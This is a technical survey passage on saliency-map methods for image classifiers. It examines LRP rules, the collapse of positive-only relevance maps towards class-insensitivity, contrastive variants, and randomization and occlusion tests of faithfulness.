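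Their second objection concerns the freedom to choose root points. If the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, DTD reduces to the gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and its root. With a root of zero, this is Gradient × Input, which DTD was supposed to improve on. If the root points move with the input, as they do under z+, their movement affects the calculation in the next layer. The theory does not limit this effect, so a suitable choice of root points could justify almost any map.

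The one-neuron example shows how much freedom there is even in a single step:

| Rule | Root point | Distance from the input |
|---|---|---|
| w² | (2.98, 0.96, 7.01) | 0.043 |
| zB | (2.96, 0.99, 7.04) | 0.061 |
| z+ | (2.94, 0.98, 7) | 0.063 |
| γ, with γ = 1 | (2.88, 0.96, 6.86) | 0.185 |
| Basic | (0, 0, 0) | 7.68 |

All five points lie on the boundary and contain no negative values. If we wanted the nearest permitted root, we would choose the w² point over the z+ point, and the second input would receive 0.73 instead of 0.4. Montavon and colleagues restricted the z+ search to a particular line because the nearest root is generally hard to find when inputs have limits. This practical reason does not make the z+ answer the correct one.

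Sixt and Landgraf contrast DTD with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Four axioms determine the Shapley values uniquely, but DTD has no comparable result. Montavon and colleagues had already accepted that many maps can satisfy conservation and positivity, and they relied on the choice of algorithm to select one. This answers the objection only if there is a good reason to choose that algorithm. The critique therefore weakens DTD as a justification for the z+ rule. The rule may still give useful maps, but researchers have to test them to find out.

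### Composite LRP

Each rule has drawbacks when used throughout a network. The basic rule usually gives a noisy map, as *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023) notes, while z+ can lose information about the class over many layers. Composite LRP combines several rules. In a typical version for VGG-16, the backward pass has these stages:

1. **The fully connected layers** use the basic or ε rule, which keeps the evidence both for and against the class. There are only three of these layers, so noise has little chance to build up.
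2. **The convolutional layers** use z+ or another αβ rule, which limits near-cancellation as the relevance spreads over the image.
3. **The first layer** may use zB or a flat rule. The flat rule gives all of a neuron's inputs equal shares, which smooths out differences between neighbouring pixels.

Suppose a late layer has a cat neuron with an activation of 5 and a dog neuron with an activation of 4, and their weights for the "cat" logit are 2 and −1. The logit is 10 − 4 = 6. The basic rule gives the cat neuron 10 and the dog neuron −4. The z+ rule then divides each amount among the inputs that activated the neuron, keeping the amount's sign. The cat's pixels receive mostly positive scores and the dog's mostly negative ones, so each animal appears mostly in one colour. If the z+ rule were used in every layer, the cat neuron would receive 6 and the dog neuron nothing.

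Kohlbrenner and colleagues proposed a combination of this kind in 2020, using the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the z+ rule in the convolutional layers. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) describes it as a suggested "best practice" for deep convolutional networks, along with a version that adds the flat rule. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* tried a similar design, using the ε rule in either the last three layers or all the fully connected layers.

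Kohlbrenner and colleagues compared combinations of LRP rules by the share of relevance that fell inside boxes drawn around the objects. They also found that their composite maps changed with the class, unlike maps made with z+ throughout. This change is more informative about faithfulness than the box measure, which is weak evidence, like any comparison with human markings.

Sixt and Landgraf accept that the composite restores class information, but argue that it does so only coarsely. In their view, the z+ rule produces a nearly fixed pattern in the convolutional layers, and the layers above can only strengthen or weaken parts of it. If the last feature maps are 8 by 8, the class can adjust the pattern only on an 8 by 8 grid. The fine detail would then have the same weakness as in Guided Grad-CAM, where the class determines which region is highlighted but not the lines within it.

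They also object to how researchers choose the rules. In a 2019 overview, Montavon and other LRP researchers advise users to inspect the network's layers and "to ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable". This may produce clearer maps, but it selects rules for how plausible the maps look to people rather than how faithfully they reflect what the network computes.

### Two theoretical accounts from 2026

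Two papers from 2026 derive LRP's rules without root points. Gibaru and Nyiri treat relevance as a flow through the network. They start from a reference that gives the proportions in which each neuron should divide its relevance, then find the conserved flow that differs least from those proportions, as measured by relative entropy, a standard way to compare distributions. Using the signed contributions as the reference gives the basic rule, using only the positive ones gives z+, and weighting the positive and negative ones separately gives αβ.

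Gibaru and Nyiri proved that, for each reference, exactly one flow achieves the minimum. But the minimum is always zero, because the corresponding rule already matches the reference proportions exactly. The result therefore shows what the rules have in common without giving a reason to prefer one. They say that it neither selects a correct reference nor guarantees a faithful map.

The same framework also yields a new rule, Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation, which compares the amounts flowing along all the connections at once instead of the proportions at each neuron. Suppose a single input feeds two hidden neurons equally, and these contribute 4 and 1 to a logit of 5. The z+ rule sends 4 units through the first neuron. The new rule also accounts for the equal contributions in the lower layer and sends about 3.33. If we multiply the first neuron's activation by 9 and divide its outgoing weight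 by 9, the network computes the same function, but the new rule now sends about 4.29 through that neuron, while z+ still sends 4. On VGG-16, the new rule mostly followed edges and textures and put only 64% of its relevance on the animals, compared with 82% for z+, so a rule can evidently conserve relevance and be mathematically optimal without producing a focused map.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the backward pass as a game in which two players move from the logit towards the pixels. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is either stops or moves to one of the neuron's inputs. If the weight on that input is negative, the turn passes to the opponent. A pixel's score is the total weight of the paths that reach it on one player's turn, minus the total weight of those that reach it on the other's.

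The players' best strategies give the ordinary gradient under one set of rules. If the rules instead have players choose inputs partly at random, the best strategies give the whole αβ family, of which DTD had justified only the z+ case. The ε term can also be interpreted as an option to leave the game, which is more attractive at neurons with weak contributions. The paper acknowledges that a network's architecture does not determine a single game, so this account does not remove the non-uniqueness that Sixt and Landgraf criticised.

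The game also has a "temperature" that adjusts the map's focus by controlling how strongly the players favour the largest contributions. A temperature of 1 gives standard LRP. In the one-neuron example, lowering it to 0.5 squares the positive contributions before dividing the relevance. This changes the z+ shares from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.69 and 0.31, and repeating it over many layers concentrates the map further. When the researchers tuned the temperature and other settings on VGG-16 to match object outlines, they got a localization score of 0.685, compared with 0.613 for the ε rule. But the ε rule did better when they removed the highest-scored pixels and measured the effect on the network's output.

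## Why positive-only rules stay focused and can ignore the class

The z+ rule passes relevance back only in positive shares, so relevance cannot cancel or grow on its way to the pixels, and the map stays smooth. But after many layers, the map may hardly depend on the class it is meant to explain.

In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) applied DTD's rules, with zB in the first layer, to trained AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet networks. For each photograph, they made one map for each of the three most likely classes and a fourth for ten classes drawn at random from the top hundred. The four maps were almost identical. When a photograph contained a zebra and an elephant, both the "zebra" map and the "African elephant" map showed both animals.

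Gu and colleagues ruled out the Taylor approximation as the cause by proving that higher-order terms would give the same rules. They concluded that the pattern comes from the ReLU masks and pooling switches, which are the same for every class. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gradient × Input uses the same masks and switches, and Sixt and colleagues measured clear differences between its maps for different classes. Sixt and colleagues instead trace the problem to the positive shares.

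### How the difference between classes shrinks

Suppose a layer has two neurons, A and B, with the same two inputs. The inputs contribute 7 and 3 to A, so the z+ rule gives them 0.7 and 0.3 of A's relevance. They contribute 4 and 6 to B, so they get 0.4 and 0.6 of B's. These shares form the matrix [[0.7, 0.4], [0.3, 0.6]], with one column for each neuron. Each column adds up to 1, so the matrix conserves relevance.

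Now suppose one class gives all its relevance to A, another gives all of it to B, and every layer has the same matrix:

| Layers passed | Starting from A | Starting from B | Difference in the first entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
| 5 | (0.57247, 0.42753) | (0.57004, 0.42996) | 0.0024 |

Because A and B use the same inputs, each layer keeps only 0.3 of the remaining difference. After five layers, a viewer could not tell the two maps apart.

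In a real network, the matrices depend on the activations, so they differ between layers and between images. The choice of class affects only the relevance at the top, which then passes through the same matrices whichever class we explain. The final map can therefore follow the image closely while ignoring the class.

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) describes the same rule as a random walk. The walk starts at the chosen logit and at each step moves from the current neuron to one of its inputs, with probability equal to that input's z+ share. A neuron's score is the probability that the walk passes through it. In the example, the walk reaches the first input in the fifth layer 57.2% of the time when it starts at A and 57.0% when it starts at B.

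### Convergence to rank 1

Multiplying the layers' matrices gives one matrix for the whole backward pass. As its columns approach the same direction, it approaches a matrix of rank 1, in which every column is a multiple of a single vector. Any starting relevance then produces a multiple of the same map. Most software rescales maps before displaying them, so the displayed maps can differ only in sign. For example, the whole map may turn negative if a class has a negative logit.

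Sixt and colleagues proved that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to a rank-1 matrix if the matrices have bounded size and approach a limit with no zero columns and no two columns at right angles.

We can picture the proof by drawing the columns of the first matrix as arrows. None of them has a negative coordinate, and together they span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix produces new arrows that are non-negative mixtures of the old ones, so they all lie inside the cone. The widest angle between two arrows therefore never increases, and under the conditions of the theorem it shrinks to zero.

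A real network has a limited number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. Sixt and colleagues simulated the convergence with random matrices shaped like VGG-16's layers, treating each filter as covering a single position. The columns' gap from perfect alignment shrank exponentially, even when half the matrix entries were zero. After seven multiplications, the columns were aligned to within the computer's rounding error.

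### What negative shares preserve

Suppose instead that the two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to A, and −1 and 3 to B. The basic rule then gives the matrix [[1.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 1.5]]. Its columns also add up to 1, but each layer doubles the difference between the two classes' relevance. After five layers, the relevance is (16.5, −15.5) for one class and (−15.5, 16.5) for the other. Each pair still adds up to 1, although its absolute values add up to 32.

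The same doubling applies to noise. If a small disturbance at the top moves 0.01 of the relevance from A to B, the first entry changes by 0.32 after five layers of this matrix, but by only about 0.00002 with the positive matrix. Each matrix scales a difference by the same factor whether it comes from noise or from the choice of class. The multiplication that stabilizes z+ maps therefore also removes information about the class, while signed shares keep this information but amplify the speckle.

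Negative shares do not guarantee that class information survives. If we keep multiplying by the signed matrix, nearly every starting vector approaches a multiple of (1, −1), so eventually only the sign and size distinguish the classes. The z+ rule uses only positive contributions, yet it keeps the two classes fully separate in this example because it gives all of A's relevance to the first input and all of B's to the second. The columns are then at right angles, a case the theorem does not cover. Collapse requires neurons that share some positively contributing inputs, as neurons in a fully connected layer usually do.

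### Measurements on three networks

To see how far trained networks collapse, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at a chosen layer with two unrelated random vectors and passed both down to the pixels. At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the two results, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For convolutional layers, they calculated it separately at each position. In the two-neuron example with positive shares, the similarity rises from 0 to 0.84 after one layer, 0.98 after two and 0.99999 after five.

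The tests used VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, and a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers on CIFAR-10. Each test used 200 images and five random vectors per image. Every method except the basic rule and DeepLIFT reached a similarity of at least 0.99, and z+ was among the fastest. Even on the small network, its median similarity was above 0.999999.

The usual α2β1 rule also collapsed, despite its negative shares. Raising the values to α=5 and β=4 reduced the collapse on VGG-16 but made the maps noisier, and considerable collapse remained on ResNet-50. This fits the trade-off in the example, although the larger negative shares did not reliably preserve information about the class.

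Sixt and colleagues also compared each method's map for the correct class with its map for a randomly chosen logit. They measured structural similarity with SSIM, which equals 1 for identical images. SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods that collapsed and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. The methods fell into the same two groups when the researchers randomized the network's weights from the top layer down. A low SSIM is weaker evidence than a high one because uninformative noise can also produce it, as LRP's developers point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022).

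Collapse can also have causes other than positive shares. PatternNet, another of the methods tested, replaces each neuron's weights in the backward pass with an estimate of the signal in its inputs. These estimates tend to point in the direction in which the layer's inputs vary most, so they resemble one another, and relevance from different neurons ends up in the same pattern. Guided Backpropagation and RectGrad also collapsed, but the theorem about matrix products does not cover them because they apply a threshold to the backward signal at each ReLU.

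Sixt and colleagues suggest reasons why researchers had not paid more attention to class-insensitivity. It is easy to blame the network for a strange map, and most images in the standard datasets show only one kind of object. They add that class-insensitivity may do little harm in some uses, such as brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local features can predict the disease and there is little conflicting evidence.

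### Why DeepLIFT escapes

DeepLIFT compares the network's activations for an image with those for a reference, such as a blank image or a blurred copy, and passes the difference in output back to the inputs. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which introduced the method, explains that it can therefore assign scores even where the gradient is zero. DeepLIFT can also treat positive and negative contributions separately.

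DeepLIFT avoids the same collapse despite this separation because it mixes the positive and negative parts again at every weighted sum. When an input rises above its reference value, it may raise one neuron through a positive weight and lower another through a negative weight. DeepLIFT counts both effects in the input's score, whereas z+ counts only the first.

Sixt and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the mixing, using only positive weights for the positive part and only negative weights for the negative part. The positive part then passes through a chain of non-negative matrices. In effect, the negative part does too, because the product of two matrices with no positive entries has no negative entries. As the theory predicted, the altered method lost its sensitivity to the class. This is good evidence that mixing the signs keeps DeepLIFT sensitive to the class. It does not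 show that DeepLIFT's maps are otherwise faithful, and they still depend on the user's choice of reference.

### Why convolution slows the collapse

In a fully connected layer, every neuron can send relevance to every input, while a convolutional neuron can send it only to a small patch. If two convolutional neurons are far apart, their patches do not overlap, so their columns in the matrix are at right angles.

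When filters cover a single position, relevance never moves between positions, so the collapse happens separately at each one. The mixture of features at a position becomes the same for every class, but the amount of relevance there can still differ. If a cat is on the left and a dog on the right, choosing a different class can change how bright each side is, but not the pattern within it.

A 3 by 3 filter lets relevance spread by one cell in each direction, so relevance from a single cell can cover 3 by 3 cells after one layer, 5 by 5 after two and 7 by 7 after three. Different parts of the image therefore mix, but more slowly than in a fully connected layer. Three layers can spread relevance from the centre over all of ResNet-50's last feature maps, which are 7 by 7, but over only a quarter of VGG-16's, which are 14 by 14.

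### Alignment with the image

Rank-1 convergence explains why the classes get the same map, but not why that map looks like the object. Zheng and colleagues propose one explanation for z+, Guided Backpropagation and RectGrad. All three methods remove terms from the ordinary backward pass, which makes the result more similar to the layer's activations. Zheng and colleagues call this a negative filtering rule, and they measure alignment by the cosine similarity between the map and the image.

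Their first theorem extends Nie and colleagues' recovery result, which needs many random filters, to all such rules. The second covers several layers in sequence and assumes that the hidden neurons' weight vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other. If the relevance reaching these neurons is proportional to their activations, the map aligns with the image at least as well as it would if the relevance were random.

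For example, suppose the image is (3, 1) and the two hidden neurons have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their activations are also 3 and 1. If the neurons' relevances are 3 and 1, the map is (3, 1), which matches the image, but if both relevances are 1, the map is (1, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the image. Filtering in the upper layers makes relevance more like the activations, which improves the alignment in the layers below. This would also explain why random weights at the top leave the map largely unchanged, since filtering still works with them.

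Zheng and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 by replacing the ordinary gradient rule with a filtering rule one layer at a time, starting from the top. Each of the three methods aligned better with the image as more layers used the filtering rule. Alignment was stronger with random weights than with trained ones, partly because the trained network's weight vectors were further from being at right angles to each other and varied more in length.

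The trained network also filtered the image. In a photograph of a bird, the maps kept the bird's edges but lost the leaves and branches. When the backward pass started from a middle layer's activations, the branches remained but the colours were still missing, which suggests that the lower layers discard colour and the higher ones discard the background. The maps' focus therefore seems to come from the features the trained layers respond to, while discarding negative terms keeps speckle from covering those features.

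The theorems do not prove all of this. The second compares two kinds of relevance at a single hidden layer, so it supports the step-by-step argument but gives no result for a deep network. It also assumes that the filters' weight vectors are mutually perpendicular, which conflicts with the first theorem's requirement of many filters, because a layer cannot have more mutually perpendicular weight vectors than each filter has weights. VGG-16's first layer has 64 filters with 27 weights each, so at most 27 of the weight vectors could be mutually perpendicular.

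Zheng and colleagues argue that their account predicts the maps better than rank-1 convergence does. In one test, they set most of the weights in the upper layers to zero instead of randomizing them, keeping only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer and only the first row and column of each convolutional filter. Much of the map's content disappeared, whereas they say rank-1 convergence predicts that the map should survive any change to the top layers. But removing so many weights also makes columns more likely to be zero or at right angles, which are the cases Sixt and colleagues excluded. With so few inputs kept, relevance also enters the convolutional layers at only a few positions and spreads slowly from there. The test therefore does not rule out the rank-1 explanation.

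In another test, the backward pass started from either the largest 10% or the smallest 10% of a layer's nonzero activations. The two maps differed when the starting layer was near the bottom, but the difference disappeared as the starting layer moved towards the top. Rank-1 convergence predicts this for z+, since different starting points should give the same map after enough layers. The two accounts seem largely compatible, and the alignment theory adds an explanation for Guided Backpropagation and RectGrad.

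Zheng and colleagues conclude that the maps show what information the network uses, not how important each pixel is. To test this, they gave a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 Guided Backpropagation maps as input in place of the images. The network was right more often about images whose maps preserved most of the evidence for its decision than about images whose maps changed that evidence greatly.

This shows that the outlines in a map can be enough for a decision, but the network might also have used features that the map omitted. "Information the network uses" is too strong a description of these maps, because even a random network's map reproduces the image, though its decisions are meaningless. A feature in the map must have activated neurons, but it need not have affected the class. Sixt and colleagues are also concerned that the maps mostly highlight contours, when other research has found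 that ImageNet classifiers rely more on texture than on shape.

### Subtracting the common pattern

If the maps for two classes share a large common pattern, subtracting one from the other should reveal what is specific to each. Zhang and colleagues do this in contrastive Excitation Backpropagation. To explain "elephant", they create a "non-elephant" output by flipping the signs of the weights that lead to the elephant logit. In the top layer, they subtract the z+ shares for "non-elephant" from those for "elephant". They then pass the difference down and set negative scores in the final map to zero.

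In the two-neuron example, suppose "elephant" gives all its relevance to A and "non-elephant" gives all of it to B. The difference between the two classes' relevance starts as (1, −1) and shrinks to (0.0024, −0.0024) after five layers. Setting the negative score to zero and rescaling gives (1, 0), so the map depends on the class.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with the pointing game on 4,952 images from PASCAL VOC 2007 and 40,137 from COCO, another dataset of everyday photographs. The harder subsets contained small objects that shared the picture with other categories. These are the percentages of hits with GoogLeNet:

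| Method | VOC, all | VOC, harder | COCO, all | COCO, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Gradient map, blurred | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Excitation Backpropagation | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| Contrastive version | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

Without the contrastive subtraction, Excitation Backpropagation was about as good as the blurred gradient. The subtraction helped most on the harder images, where a method has to distinguish between objects. It also raised the deconvnet's score on the harder VOC images from 49.4% to 67.7%.

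The ranking reversed when the task was to draw a box around the main object in ImageNet photographs. The error rate was 38.7% without the contrast and 57.0% with it. Zhang and colleagues explain that the contrastive map usually highlights only the most distinctive part of an object, while the box has to cover all of it.

Gu and colleagues apply the same idea to LRP in two ways. The first subtracts a map for all the other classes, with the target's score spread evenly among them, and the second reverses the target's weights in the last layer. Both versions separated zebras from elephants, and the second also separated individual neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer. For a photograph of a toyshop, LRP gave almost the same map for eight neurons, while the second version's maps highlighted a toy lion for one neuron and a gorilla for another. Covering the patch highlighted in a neuron's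 map usually reduced that neuron's activation more than any other's. The small differences that survive the z+ rule therefore contain real information.

The gain was much smaller in a test on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Gu and colleagues covered a nine-by-nine patch at each map's highest point and measured how much the correct class's activation fell. On VGG-16, the average drop was 0.371 for LRP, 0.384 and 0.391 for its two contrastive versions, and 0.448 for Guided Backpropagation. On AlexNet, the contrastive versions did best. Since Guided Backpropagation did best on VGG-16, a map can do well on this test without being class-sensitive.

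Subtracting an average of the other classes can also create errors. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) gives an example in which penalties from two other classes reduce the relevant input's score to zero, and a different input receives the relevance instead. The paper's alternative starts from the gradient of the softmax, which penalises each class in proportion to its probability.

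Sixt and colleagues object that subtraction does not change the convergence. It magnifies the remaining difference but cannot recover information that the chain of matrices has already removed. Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation introduces negative values only in the final fully connected layer, so Sixt and colleagues expect the map to become insensitive to the class again if the network has more fully connected layers below that one.

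### What composite LRP leaves unsolved

Composite LRP keeps the signs throughout the fully connected layers, where relevance would otherwise collapse fastest. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, illustrate the benefit with VGG-16's maps of a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog and a tiger cat. The maps for the two classes highlighted the same areas when a single rule was used throughout, but each highlighted the right animal with the composite.

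One of their variants used the flat rule, which ignores the weights and activations, in all the convolutional layers. Its maps were coarse but still separated the cat from the dog. The flat rule adds no class information, so the fully connected layers must have supplied it. Sarpong and Commey describe composite LRP as more faithful in practice than any single rule, and this example supports that view when it comes to highlighting the right object.

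The class has little influence on the finer detail, as Sixt and Landgraf object. When Sixt and colleagues traced random relevance vectors through VGG-16, the vectors stayed distinct in the fully connected layers but began to align as soon as the αβ rule was applied. Randomizing the upper layers changed the brightness of each region but left the structure inside it much the same. Switching the class from one dog breed to another could therefore hardly change which details of the fur or face appear.

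The composite helps less on ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer. Average pooling comes before that layer, so the class can favour one position over another there only through the activations. The αβ rule then spreads relevance across the small 7 by 7 grid. Sixt and colleagues found that the composite did not prevent the collapse across the whole image. Its success on VGG-16 is therefore weak evidence that it works on ResNets.

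## What randomization and occlusion tests say about focused maps

Positive-only rules lose much of the influence of the upper layers, so their heatmaps should change little when researchers replace those layers' learned weights with random ones. Guided Backpropagation and many LRP rules do badly on this randomization test. But the same methods often do well on occlusion tests, in which researchers hide the highest-scored regions and measure the effect on the output.

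### The original randomization test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, worked with an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet and with smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Their main test had four steps:

1. Compute a map with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random ones and compute a new map of the same image.
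3. Continue downwards one block at a time, leaving the blocks above random, until no learned weights remain. On Inception v3, this took 17 steps.
4. Compare each new map with the original, using SSIM, a comparison of edge directions, and the rank correlation of the pixel scores with and without their signs.

They also randomized single layers while keeping all the others trained.

When Adebayo and colleagues randomized the model's layers, the gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed the same no matter how many layers they randomized. They concluded that the two guided methods cannot help with tasks that depend on what the model has learned, such as debugging it.

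Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's shape remained visible after several blocks had been randomized. The rank correlation stayed high when the signs of the scores were ignored, but fell to zero almost immediately when they were included. The shape comes from multiplying by the image, which leaves the bird's outline in the map even if the gradient is random.

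The randomization test had no fixed threshold for passing. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM was one of the highest, close to Guided Backpropagation's, so by this measure its maps changed less than most. Grad-CAM's pass therefore depended on other evidence, including how the maps looked.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them, though it could only guess on new images. Its gradient maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the correct labels, and its Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The Guided Backpropagation maps also changed, but most of the digit still had positive scores, so a viewer could easily have mistaken them for sensible explanations.

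### Guided Backpropagation after the bug fix

Part of the Guided Backpropagation result was wrong. Sixt and colleagues got different maps when they repeated the test, and confirmed a bug in the original code. The bug had kept the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical even when the early layers were random. Correct maps do change when those layers are randomized, which fits Nie and colleagues' finding that a random first layer blurs the map.

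Even with the bug fixed, the method fails the test because its map still does not depend on VGG-16's last layer. DTD and z+, which were not in the original test, also fail. Randomizing the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole map for these two methods, so Sixt and colleagues compared each new map with both the original map and its inverse, and kept the higher SSIM.

Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, reported more favourable results. They randomized one layer at a time in five networks, using 900 ImageNet images, and passed a method if the average SSIM between its original and randomized maps was no higher than 0.99. All seven methods passed, including Guided Backpropagation. The threshold is lenient, since people rate the similarity of two pictures as excellent at an SSIM of 0.99. Averaging over layers can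 also hide a map's failure to change when the last layer is randomized, if randomizing the early layers changes it a lot. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM were still the least sensitive methods on VGG-16 and both ResNets.

### The opposite ranking on occlusion

Binder and colleagues compared randomization with occlusion on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, using 1,000 ImageNet images. For the occlusion test, they took the 30 regions with the highest average scores in each map, replaced them one at a time with the same regions from a blurred copy of the image, and recorded how quickly the class probability fell.

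Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP lowered the probability much faster than the gradient map, Gradient × Input or Integrated Gradients. On the randomization test, the gradient-based methods did better.

One LRP version included negative evidence by using the αβ rule with a different β for each neuron, calculated from its positive and negative contributions and capped at 3. Without the cap, this formula gives the basic rule. For the earlier neuron with contributions of 3, 2 and −4.9, β would be 49, but the cap reduces it to 3. The cap therefore keeps some negative evidence while limiting the huge shares that arise when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel.

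Several of LRP's developers co-wrote the paper, so they have an interest in defending the method. The paper gives two main reasons for the conflicting results, and readers can check each independently.

### How noise lowers the similarity score

For two maps A and B, SSIM compares small patches at the same position with the formula

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

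Here μ is a patch's average score, σ² is its variance, and σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches. The small constants C₁ and C₂ keep the formula stable. If the maps are unrelated noise, their covariance is zero and the second fraction is close to zero. Binder and colleagues proved that if the averages are fixed and the covariance is not negative, expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. A low SSIM is a good result in the randomization test, so pure noise would do extremely well.

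Suppose a map consists of a meaningful pattern with a variance of 1 and noise with a variance of 9, and randomizing the weights leaves the pattern unchanged but produces new, unrelated noise. The covariance between the two maps is then 1 and each map's variance is 10, so if their averages are equal and SSIM's constants are negligible, SSIM is 2/20, or 0.1. The map seems to have changed almost completely, although its meaningful part is the same. With a noise variance of only 0.1, SSIM would be 0.91.

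Shattered gradients add a lot of such noise to gradient maps, which gives these maps an advantage on this test. Changing the measure does not solve the problem, because Binder and colleagues proved similar results for rank correlation and for the average squared difference between rescaled maps. Two unrelated maps with an average score of zero would differ by 2 on the squared-difference measure. The gradient and Integrated Gradients maps came close to this value, as we would expect if they were mostly noise.

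### What survives randomization

Their other explanation is that randomizing the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour unchanged. If a pixel has no effect on the output of the trained lower layers, it can't affect the network's output, so a faithful map should give it a score of zero both before and after randomization.

In one test, VGG-16's weights were kept up to layer 12 and the rest were randomized five times. The LRP maps still highlighted the outlines of a fish and a golf ball, and still gave low scores to a lake surface and grass. Maps of the activations at layer 12 already showed much of the same pattern.

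Strong activations also tend to keep their influence when weights are random. Suppose two regions send activations of 5 and 1 to a neuron through random weights. If the strong region's contribution is positive, the weak region's contribution equals or exceeds it only about 6% of the time, compared with 25% if the activations were equal. Binder and colleagues proved a general version of this result for groups of inputs to a single neuron. The proof does not cover a whole network, but the activations they measured in the three trained networks gave similarly low probabilities.

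Skip connections preserve even more, because they carry activations past the random weights. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late convolutional layer of a ResNet-34, the logits for the 1,000 classes were still clearly correlated with the original ones. LRP scores passing through the skip connection hardly changed, while those passing through the random layer changed a lot. Since the skip connection contributed more, the full map looked almost the same, which correctly reflected how little the output had changed.

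This example is a weaker defence against the original test, which randomizes the last layer first. After that, the logits no longer measure the original classes, even if skip connections preserve the activations in earlier layers.

### What remains of the class-insensitivity charge

Binder and colleagues accept that randomizing a network's weights should have some effect on a map, but they show that a faithful map may keep part of its pattern. In their view, the test can show whether there is an effect, but it should not be used to rank methods by how much their maps change.

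The strongest evidence that positive-only maps ignore the class is Sixt and colleagues' finding that the maps for different logits of one trained network are nearly identical. Noise cannot explain this similarity, because noise lowers SSIM. How much of a network survives randomization is also irrelevant, because the comparison involved no randomization.

Strong activations can explain why the same regions matter to several classes, but not why those regions should have the same sign for each class. If a dog is evidence for "dog" and against "cat", its region should change sign between the two maps. Using z+ in every layer loses this difference.

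The occlusion results are evidence that Guided Backpropagation and LRP find regions that affect the output. They are not evidence that the maps explain why the network chose one class over another, because most ImageNet photographs have one main object, and a map can find it without depending on the class.

### Revised randomization tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two revisions of the model parameter randomization test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT averages maps over several noisy samples before comparing them, to reduce the effect of random speckle. Efficient MPRT randomizes the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes, instead of comparing maps pixel by pixel. It assumes that a trained network should produce a more orderly map than a random one. An earlier version, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), reports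 that both tests gave more reliable results than the original.

Neither revision replaces a test that compares maps for different classes. Efficient MPRT compares a trained network with a fully randomized one, so a method whose maps depend only on the early layers could pass. Guided Backpropagation might pass this way, since its maps from trained networks leave out background that appears in its maps from random ones.

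Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found little correlation between its maps before and after randomization, and took this as a sign that the maps showed what the model sees. This conclusion is too strong, because noisy maps would also correlate weakly. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still gave Guided Backpropagation as their example of a sanity-check failure. The example remains reasonable despite the bug, given the later results for the last layer and for different logits.

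### Unnatural images and retraining

Unlike randomization tests, occlusion tests leave the network intact, but they change the image. A photograph with blurred or grey patches may be unlike anything in the training data, so the network's output can fall even if the patches covered nothing important.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy can fall because altered images are unfamiliar to a network. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images with the average colour, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained enough information to identify most of the images, and most of the original fall was due to the images being unfamiliar.

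The choice of fill also affects the result. Filling an area with average grey hides a red bird but barely changes a grey road. Blurring an area keeps its colours but removes its texture, so it mainly tests whether the network needs the texture. Binder and colleagues chose blurred patches to keep the images more natural, but acknowledge that different fills give different measurements.

Hooker and colleagues proposed an alternative, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), which replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour and then trains a new network. Kim and colleagues later used this kind of retraining test for RectGrad.

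An artificial dataset shows why retraining helps. Only four of its 16 features were informative, and the worst possible ranking put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell as the useless features were removed, which made the ranking look good. When the model was retrained, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

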